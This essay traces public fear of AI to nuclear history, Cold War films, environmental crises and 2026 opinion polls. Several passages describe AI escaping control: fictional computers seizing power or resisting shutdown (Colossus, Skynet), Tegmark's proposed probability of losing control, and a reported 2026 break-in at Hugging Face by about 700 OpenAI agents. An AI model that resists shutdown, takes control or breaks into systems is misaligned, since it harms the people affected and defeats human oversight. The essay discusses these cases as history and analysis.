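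The report ends less confidently, allowing a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. It adds that a reaction which stopped within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the whole world's atmosphere, and it calls for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Wellerstein also doubts that anyone can say how closely this reasoning matches what the physicists relied on before the first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945. He has seen references to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, but not the report itself.

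At Trinity, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, was stunned by how long the flash lasted and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe told Horgan that the idea never crossed his mind because he was worried that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. The physicists who had done the calculations trusted them, and most of the remaining doubters, such as Conant and Compton, had not worked on them.

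Another outsider, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman, asked before an underwater test in 1946 whether the explosion might detonate the sea, though he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He called the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" exceedingly weak. But Wellerstein thinks Bridgman worried less about the sea than about the public, who might turn against all science if they learned that the argument for safety had been flimsy. That March, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe gave the public a simpler argument based on the stars. Even inside the sun, he wrote, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon nuclei is so slow that using up the carbon would take millions of years, and reactions in the material around a bomb would be rarer still.

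### Three in a million

Most people who know this story have heard a probability with it. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a Sunday magazine in 1959. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Nautilus repeats her figure. Horgan and the *Guardian* article copied in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* instead give "one in three million", which is nine times smaller.

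Bethe rejected any such figure. When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley used it in 1975 to argue that the danger was real, Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The 1946 report supports the first part of that statement, since its method produces a ratio of energy lost to energy gained and does not convert it into a probability. A probability could only express how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake or missed a process. They admitted that possibility without quantifying it, so Bethe sounded surer in 1976 than his colleagues had in 1946. The figure itself comes from a journalist's account of what Compton remembered after seventeen years.

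Dudley had also asked for a modern recalculation, which Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California published in 1979. They ruled out an explosion spreading through the air or sea. Wellerstein explains that an explosion could spread through the oceans only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium as they do and the bomb had a yield of 20 million megatons.

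In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students drew on this doubtful number when they proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. They tested how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones in simple games, then extended the results to larger gaps in ability. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark's calculations gave a 90 percent chance that a highly advanced AI would be a threat. Tegmark hopes that if several companies agreed on a method, the results would create political pressure for safety.

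Such a calculation is harder for AI because nobody has an equivalent of the physicists' two rates. The physicists knew the forces between nuclei well enough to exaggerate every uncertainty and still get a clear answer. A figure for AI depends on guesses about how capable a future system will be and what goals it will have, and changing the guesses changes the answer. In September 2026 Tegmark told CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that the chance of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%" if nobody restrained the race. That is compatible with 90 percent, but it is a judgement, not a calculation. His proposal would still make companies write down their reasoning so that others could challenge it, as Bridgman had wanted the bomb makers to do.

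### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin* that printed Bethe's articles also published the best-known image of nuclear fear. Scientists who had worked on the bomb in Chicago founded the publication in 1945, and in June 1947 it put a clock on its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, was married to one of those scientists and chose the time because it looked right to her. In 1949, after the Soviet Union's first atomic test, the editor moved the hands to three minutes. That change made the clock a measure of danger, and a board of experts now sets it each year. The hands stood furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, as the Cold War ended.

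In January 2026 the board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, down from 89 the year before and the closest it had ever been. The board blamed growing hostility between the United States, Russia and China, and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It also cited climate change, new biological dangers, and AI, including its military use and its ability to spread false information.

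The clock's setting isn't a measurement, because no formula converts a treaty or a warming ocean into a number of seconds. Nobody can say how many of the 85 seconds are due to AI. The clock matters here because it connects AI with an image that people already associate with the bomb. Someone who hears about it on the news may reasonably conclude that experts consider AI the same kind of danger as nuclear weapons, although most of the board's concerns about AI have little to do with superintelligence.

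### Machines that err, obey or choose

Computers entered nuclear defence because missiles left little time to decide. In 1958 the American air force began operating SAGE, a network of large computers that combined radar reports and guided fighter aircraft. Automated warning systems soon gave false alarms. In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as a missile attack. In November 1979 a training exercise appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the North American air defence command, and a faulty chip caused more false warnings there the following June. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight glinted off clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the system was wrong.

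In each of these cases the machine made a mistake and people caught it. Novelists and film-makers imagined mistakes that people did not catch in time. In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, a component fails and sends American bombers a genuine order to attack Moscow. The error becomes a catastrophe because human rules require the crews to ignore any voice that later calls them back. Moscow is destroyed, and the American president has New York bombed to prove that the attack was an accident.

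In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a device that will poison the world if a nuclear weapon explodes on its territory, and has made it impossible to switch off so that the threat will be believable. When one American bomber gets through, the device goes off as designed. *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) had presented much the same arrangement as wise. Its alien visitor explains that his people gave robots irrevocable power to punish aggression and have lived in peace ever since.

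*Colossus: The Forbin Project* shows what life under that peace might be like. The historian Stephen Mihm, writing in the Sun Journal, recounts how the American defence computer becomes self-aware, joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and threatens nuclear attack unless humanity submits. Colossus clearly makes its own choices, but it claims to be doing its job, since its makers built it to prevent war and war has stopped. It combines the over-literal servant of Goethe's poem with an opponent who can outplay its makers, two figures that older stories of artificial creatures kept apart. Of the Cold War films, this one is therefore closest to the modern argument about superintelligence, though Colossus keeps people alive and expects them to love it eventually.

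The computer in *WarGames* (1983) obeys its instructions for most of the film. The air force has put it in charge of launching missiles because too many human crews refused to turn their keys in a drill. A teenager looking for unreleased games dials into it and asks to play "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer cannot tell the game from a real war, so it shows NORAD a simulated Soviet attack and starts working out the launch codes. Only at the end does it decide for itself not to launch, after it plays out every possible war and concludes that nobody can win.

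In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet decides in an instant that all people are a threat, not just the enemy, and deliberately starts a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet attacked Russia after its frightened operators tried to switch it off, because it knew the Russian reply would kill the operators. The sequel thus includes an idea that AI safety researchers take seriously, that a system with any goal may resist being shut down. Their argument does not depend on the hatred and robot soldiers that accompany this idea in the film.

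Nuclear weapons gave writers a way to make a computer dangerous. A computer in the 1960s filled a room and had no body, so it was hard to imagine it harming anyone far away, but one that controlled missiles could kill millions. Mihm expects readers to recognize the phrase "a Skynet scenario," which suggests that the films gave people a vocabulary for the fear, though it doesn't show that people would be less afraid without the films.

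PopMatters' *Today's AI Sublime Was Forged in Cold War Cinema's Atomic Monsters* makes the larger claim that atomic films of the 1950s were a "rehearsal" for fear of AI. Its examples include the giant ants in *Them!* (1954) and Godzilla, a monster awakened by bomb tests. As in AI stories, experts in these films release something they cannot control. But few of the films the essay discusses contain a thinking machine, and it does not address whether audiences transferred their fear of the bomb to AI.

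### Reagan watches WarGames

Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of computer warfare, recounts what happened after President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after the film's release. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear weapons with his advisers and members of Congress, Reagan described the plot at length. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

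The inquiry led to National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. It warned that foreign states, criminals and others could break into government computers, and it gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting those computers. Members of Congress objected to a spy agency having that power over civilian systems, and a 1987 law moved much of the work elsewhere.

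This is stronger evidence than a resemblance or a citation, because the record identifies the film, the viewer, the question and the result. But Reagan was asking about intruders, and the directive covers break-ins and eavesdropping without mentioning computers that act on their own. It is therefore a mistake to credit *WarGames* with making governments fear AI, because the part of its plot that led to the directive was the break-in.

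While writing the film's script, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had written in 1967 about the vulnerability of shared computers. He told them that an outsider really might be able to dial in. Specialists had therefore known about the danger for sixteen years before the film brought it to the president's attention, and the film probably made their warning more urgent rather than introducing a new idea.

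### The bomb as a model for AI policy

Writers on AI policy use the bomb as a source of lessons as well as a warning. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about governing AI. Some cover the first years after the discovery of fission, and others cover rivalry between states, international agreements or the safety rules for nuclear power stations. Each author names the precedent, so these borrowings are documented, unlike most of the comparisons made about films.

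Some writers on AI borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Under mutual assured destruction, neither nuclear power attacks first because the other could still destroy it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors adapted this idea as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because rivals could sabotage the computers they need. Other writers use nuclear history to show what to avoid. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and some writers conclude that rivals will refuse any AI treaty that locks in one country's lead. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that because Soviet spies obtained secrets even from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, an AI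 company cannot count on a lead long enough to leave its safety work until the last moment.

Nuclear history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered giving up control of the most powerful weapon ever made, so a proposal for international control of AI has at least some precedent. Hatz counts this as a benefit, but it is a modest one because those governments decided against giving up control.

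The first problem with comparing AI to the bomb is materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare, hard to make and radioactive. An AI system is software, and once someone leaks a trained model, others can copy it without building anything. Several proposals would therefore control the advanced chips used for training, since only a few companies make them. But chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect. It is even harder to detect what people use them for, because the same computers can serve a hospital or an army, and AI systems change faster than any inspectorate is likely to. The difficulty of inspection is the usual objection to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

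Ownership also differs, since governments ran the early nuclear programmes and private companies lead in AI. PopMatters observes that chatbots, unlike warheads, come from firms that want to please their users. No AI event has made opinion converge as it did after Hiroshima. Nuclear diplomats argued about what to do, but nobody needed to persuade them that the weapon worked. Many people still doubt that a superintelligence is possible, even after a 2023 statement by researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

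Hatz replies to critics that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. A theory of deterrence can help describe a rivalry without fitting it exactly, and it is useful to learn that nuclear inspection would fail for AI. This is a reason not to drop the comparison altogether, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that the comparison misleads people, partly because of how Hatz chose the 43 works. All of them use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the people who wrote them already thought it was worth consulting. They are also specialists, who usually spell out the differences. Someone who hears only that chips are the uranium of AI will understand why a government might want to track them, but may wrongly assume that a detector at a port could find them.

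## Environmental collapse and slow, shared damage

A few people could start a nuclear war by giving an order. Environmental damage usually builds up from millions of ordinary acts, such as spraying an orchard or driving to work, and none of the people involved wants the result. They may not notice the harm for years, because each act adds little and the effects come later. By then the damage may have passed a point after which it continues even if everyone stops. Beard and Bronson (2023) similarly observe in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that a handful of leaders control the world's nuclear weapons, while nearly everyone contributes to climate change, though very unequally.

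Of the fears about AI, gradual disempowerment best fits this pattern of slow, shared damage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how it could happen without any machine rebelling.

### The town in Silent Spring

*Silent Spring* (1962), a book about pesticides by the American marine biologist Rachel Carson, opens with a fable about a town surrounded by orchards and trout streams. Chickens and cattle begin to die. Children fall ill while playing and die within hours. In spring, no birds sing and no bees visit the apple blossom. A white powder had fallen on the roofs and fields some weeks earlier. Carson rules out witchcraft and enemy action, and writes, "The people had done it themselves." She then says that the town is imaginary and that she knows of no place that has suffered all these misfortunes, though each has happened somewhere.

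The rest of the book explains how the damage accumulates. The insecticide DDT stays in soil for years, so each spraying adds to what is left from the last. According to an old saying, a pound per acre was harmless, but Carson reports up to 113 pounds per acre under apple trees. Insects also evolved resistance, which led farmers to use stronger poisons. Carson objected that people were using insecticides everywhere with little study of what else they would harm, but she did not want to ban them all.

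Scientists already knew much of this. The biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote in an afterword to the book that the evidence was scattered through technical papers until Carson combined it into one picture that anyone could understand. Garrard writes in *Beginnings* that modern environmentalism is generally agreed to start with her fable. That is fair for the popular movement, but William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn had published books in the 1940s warning that soil erosion and pollution threatened civilisation.

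Carson used the fear of the bomb to explain the new danger from chemicals. She called them the "little-recognized partners of radiation" and compared them with strontium 90, a product of nuclear tests that falls with rain, enters crops and settles in human bones. Many of her readers already worried about fallout. The environmental and nuclear sources of fear therefore overlap, and anything AI writers took from one may have come from the other.

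### Nuclear winter

The two fears merged completely in 1983, when Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study known as TTAPS, after the initials of their surnames. They argued that burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The soot would block sunlight, and crops would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. They calculated that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C after a war of several thousand megatons.

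Nuclear winter seemed more plausible because Luis and Walter Alvarez had proposed in 1980 that dust from an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs by blocking sunlight. But the TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it had no winds to carry warmth from the oceans to the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included these effects and found much milder cooling. They judged the most apocalyptic conclusions extremely unlikely. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model, in which the soot stayed up for years, and found that a full-scale war could cool the earth by an average of 7 to 8 °C. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere and what effects a smaller war would have.

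Sagan described the danger in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine, nearly two months before the study appeared in *Science*, and other scientists criticised him for it. Beard and Bronson think scientific concern about human extinction may have influenced policy most directly in this case. They quote the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev telling Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. The remark is good evidence that Gorbachev knew of Sagan's work, but he also had strong economic reasons to limit the arms race.

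### Ozone and the charge of false alarm

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol sprays, foams and refrigerators partly because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realised that this stability made them dangerous. CFCs survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, a form of oxygen that shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

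Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Over Antarctica, cloud particles that form in the winter cold turn chlorine into more reactive forms, and a related cycle destroys ozone quickly when sunlight returns in spring. Ozone loss lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

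British scientists reported the Antarctic "ozone hole" in 1985, after it had been growing for several years. A NASA satellite had recorded it too, but the data-processing software had flagged the low ozone readings as possible errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole. The treaty at first required countries only to halve CFC production, but later amendments banned it. Agreement was easier because few companies made CFCs and some of them expected to sell the substitutes.

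The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole. The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to NASA (2025), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) explains that an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air, prolonged the ozone losses. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000. Researchers expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by the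 2070s.

The ozone warnings of the 1980s were not a false alarm, even though the disaster never came. Scientists had warned about what would happen if CFC production continued, and the Montreal Protocol phased it out. In 2009 Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, in which about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. The simulation could be wrong in detail, but it uses reactions that chemists have measured in the laboratory and whose products they have found in the Antarctic stratosphere.

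This defence is easy to abuse, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim that people listened. It should count only if people acted on the warning and independent evidence shows that the harm would otherwise have come. Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation does not meet the first condition, because plant breeders had developed the new wheat before his book appeared. Levy points out in *Dreaming of the End of the World* that almost no expert in the 1970s predicted an ice age and that most papers of that decade forecast warming. Climate sceptics nevertheless often cite the supposed ice age prediction as another failure.

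If governments heeded a warning about AI, it would probably be hard to show afterwards that the warning had been right. Suppose countries agreed to stop developing more capable systems, and no catastrophe followed. Supporters would credit the agreement, while critics would say there had never been any danger. Scientists could settle the argument over ozone by measuring chlorine, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the danger from an AI system that was never built.

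### Climate change

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out the basic effect of carbon dioxide on the earth's temperature in 1896, and later told general readers that doubling the amount in the air would cause about 4 °C of warming. In 1981 James Hansen and colleagues forecast that the warming would stand out from natural variation by the end of the century, which it did. Governments found it much harder to act on warming than on ozone, because almost every industry burned fossil fuels and no cheap substitute was ready.

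Climate change also has the clearest points of no return. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, so beyond some threshold the loss could continue even if temperatures stopped rising. Scientists do not know exactly where such thresholds lie, and because the sea could take centuries to rise to its new level, a person could live through the crossing of one without seeing much change.

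Levy observes that forecasts of climate change more often include the loss of coastal cities, the displacement of millions of people and smaller food supplies than extinction. Climate change is therefore a better model for the fear that AI will cause social collapse or a gradual loss of control than for the fear of sudden extinction.

### Precaution and its objection

The historian Linda Lear, introducing a later edition of Carson's book, writes that scientific evidence is always incomplete and that scientists will disagree about what proves harm. The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before harm is proven. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weak version, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement,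 which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures even if the link between cause and harm is not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks too, so a rule that forbids any action with a possible risk would forbid the precautions as well. Banning DDT protects birds but may increase deaths from malaria, which is why the 2001 treaty restricting DDT still allows its use against disease-carrying mosquitoes. Halting AI could likewise delay new medicines or give a less careful country the lead.

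One answer is to limit strict precaution to irreversible catastrophes, and Sunstein himself has defended a version of this. The rule gives clear guidance if only one of the options could lead to such a catastrophe. It is much less helpful to someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction but might also prevent it, for instance by stopping a pandemic.

The weak version of the precautionary principle supports safety tests and research on AI, which few people oppose in theory. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need either version to argue for stopping AI development, because they consider extinction almost certain if it continues. The principle matters more to people who think the chance of extinction is small or unknown but still want development to stop.

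### What carried over to AI

The evidence that environmental fears shaped the fear of AI is weaker than the evidence for the bomb or for stories about artificial creatures, and much of it shows only that the two fears are similar. The best documented link is *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology, which builds things from individual molecules, could copy themselves out of control and cause human extinction.

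Joy illustrated unintended consequences with DDT, which had produced resistant mosquitoes. Carson had made this point in 1962, but in a footnote Joy credited Laurie Garrett's *The Coming Plague*, a 1994 book about epidemics. He also cited an article by Amory and Hunter Lovins on the ecological dangers of genetically engineered crops, and quoted the engineer Eric Drexler's warning that tiny self-copying machines could outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust.

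Bill Joy's main historical model was the atomic bomb. He wrote at length about Oppenheimer and the failure of international control, and his example of success was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He did not use the ozone treaty, which would have been an encouraging precedent for his proposal to give up some kinds of research. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight.

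Joy's essay comes closest to the environmental pattern when it quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people might let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually the decisions would be too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". As with environmental damage, ordinary choices lead, without any plan, to a point of no return. Kaczynski's ideal was wild nature, so environmental ideas may have influenced him. But Samuel Butler had described the same dependence in *Erewhon*, ninety years before *Silent Spring*, so a writer could reach the argument without the environmental movement.

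Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence. American social scientists wrote about neighbourhoods "tipping" in the 1950s, long before climate scientists adopted "tipping point", so an AI researcher who uses the phrase need not have borrowed it from climate science. "Moratorium" is just as ambiguous. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. None of its examples of earlier pauses was environmental; they included human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

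Some public figures have openly compared AI to climate change. In May 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that AI might prove a more urgent threat than climate change, and that the remedy for climate change was at least clear. That October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed an expert panel on AI inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. His proposal led to the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is well documented that Sunak borrowed the climate panel's way of assessing evidence, but people already feared AI before he did so.

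### Opposition to data centres

AI can also worry people for environmental reasons, because the data centres that run it use large amounts of electricity and water. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults, 65 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24 percent supported one. The poll offered opponents three possible reasons, and 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. About 42 percent of all adults opposed a local data centre at least partly because of its water use.

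The poll's answer option about electricity concerns household bills as much as the environment. Its list of options also left out any danger from AI itself, so the poll does not measure how many opponents had that in mind. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from the Salata Institute, Harvard's climate institute, reports polling that suggests many Americans care more about how a data centre would affect life in their community than about power bills.

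Later polling suggests that opposition to data centres and fear of AI are largely separate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent between the spring and summer of 2026. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, moving from 42 to 39 percent. Among frequent AI users, 29 percent expected a negative effect, compared with 54 percent of non-users. Yet the two groups opposed local data centres at similar rates, 60 percent of frequent users and 64 percent of non-users.

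This opposition has already led New York and Texas to pause permits for large data centres. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion. Local moratoriums can slow the construction of computing capacity, as some people who fear superintelligence want, but residents who vote for them may only be trying to protect the water supply.

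## What surveys and experiments show about the causes of public fear

Americans' answers about whether AI might end humanity vary widely with the question. In polls published in September and October 2026, the share who worried about it or thought the risk high ranged from 33 to 73 percent. Few people have a clear idea of how it might happen, whereas residents can say whether they want a data centre nearby because they know roughly what it would bring.

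### What the pollsters asked

Quinnipiac's 73 percent is the highest figure. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports a sample of 1,202 adults. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports an online poll by the London firm Public First for the news site Politico. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports an earlier poll of registered voters. YouGov (2023) asked the oldest question in the table, within two weeks of the open letter calling for a pause in AI training.

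| Poll | Interviews | What people rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35% |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
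| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | Published October 2026, national panel | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High risk 33% |
| Fox News | 28 February–2 March 2026, 1,004 registered voters | Concern that AI will eventually take control of humans | Extremely or very concerned 52% |
| YouGov | 3 April 2023, 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | Very concerned 19%, somewhat 27% |

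Much of the difference between the three autumn polls comes from the milder answers. Politico combined its three groups and reported that 63 percent of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Without the people who called the risk moderate, the figure is 37 percent. That is close to the 38 percent in the Quinnipiac poll who were very concerned and the 33 percent in the ABC poll who saw a high risk. The agreement may be partly luck, but it is safer to say that about a third of Americans are seriously alarmed than that nearly three-quarters are.

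Fox's poll had no "somewhat concerned" option, so people in the middle had to pick a side, and 52 percent of respondents chose concern. The question was also about AI taking control, which people could survive.

The clearest evidence that wording affects people's answers comes from two surveys in April 2023. YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Eleven days later, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how likely extinction from AI was. It estimated that 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 percent within ten. About 4 percent chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction from a list. Opinion cannot have changed that much in eleven days, so many people evidently worry about extinction from AI even though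 they consider it unlikely.

In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 percent were concerned. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should be concerned about this broader possibility as about AI alone. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys. The name "AI" may also remind people of robots and films more than "a technology" does, which would be a small effect of culture on the polls. YouGov did not ask comparable groups both questions at the same time, so the surveys can't separate these explanations.

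Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use them to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September. Quinnipiac also found more worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. Older fears remain common too. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 percent picked nuclear war and 34 percent climate change.

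### The events of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own systems a week later, according to its technical report. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, another leading AI company, and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Public First began its interviews for Politico the next day.

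People who heard this news had a reason to be afraid that was unrelated to Revelation or *Frankenstein*. A single September poll cannot show whether the news increased fear, because that requires asking the same question before and after. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 55 percent expected more harm in March, and 53 percent did in September. The larger change came earlier, when the share rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

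Other surveys found widespread worry before July. Chapman University in California ranks Americans' fears every year. In its 2026 survey, conducted in the spring, fears about AI reached the top ten for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fear that AI would harm the political process came third, and fear that it would harm the economy came seventh. Corrupt government officials came first, as they usually do.

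These results don't rule out that the summer's events affected the fear of extinction, because people can become more afraid of a rogue machine without changing their minds about whether AI helps with shopping. The effect of a warning also depends on whether people believe it. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

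An earlier fall in concern may be the best evidence that news affects public fear. When YouGov repeated its question about the end of the human race in November 2023, concern had slipped from 46 to 43 percent. A year later it was 36 percent in a survey of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. AI systems had become more capable in the meantime and *The Terminator* was still well known, but the wave of warnings from the spring of 2023 had passed. The timing suggests that those warnings had raised concern, but the size and perhaps the make-up of the samples also changed.

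### A rise among liberals only

By 2026 concern about extinction had risen again, but among American liberals and not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent.

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports a similar split on a broader question, whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share who felt more concerned rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It hardly changed among moderates in both parties. Pew did its interviews before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have started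 the divergence.

Inherited culture explains this rise poorly, because the liberals surveyed in 2026 had grown up with the same films and much the same religious teaching as those surveyed in 2023. A constant cause cannot by itself produce a 19-point rise in three years, let alone one limited to half the country. Religious belief in the apocalypse is the weakest explanation. Evangelical Protestants are more likely than other Americans to expect the world to end soon, but they are mostly conservative, so if their beliefs were driving the trend, conservatives should have led it.

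Old stories may have left both sides equally ready to fear AI once news triggered that fear. Their fears could then have separated because they heard different news or trusted different people to interpret it. The nearly equal figures for 2023 are what we would expect if both sides had inherited the same readiness. But in that case the news and its interpreters explain the change, and the stories explain at most the common starting point. That starting point could also have other causes, since in 2023 both sides were meeting ChatGPT for the first time.

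Politics is the most obvious possible explanation for the change. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and in the ABC poll 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40 percent of Democrats. Pew found that the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 to 75 percent in two years, while the share of Republicans stayed at around 70 percent. CBS reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about AI in other respects. Democrats may therefore have become more hostile to AI in general, and their answers about extinction may reflect that hostility.

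Views divide less clearly by party than this suggests. CBS found that they did not closely follow party. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) shows that the two groups were equally likely, at 17 percent, to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. The main difference was that 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters chose the next answer down, a "significant" risk. Politicians have not divided strictly by party either. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined the same forum on the dangers of AI in September.

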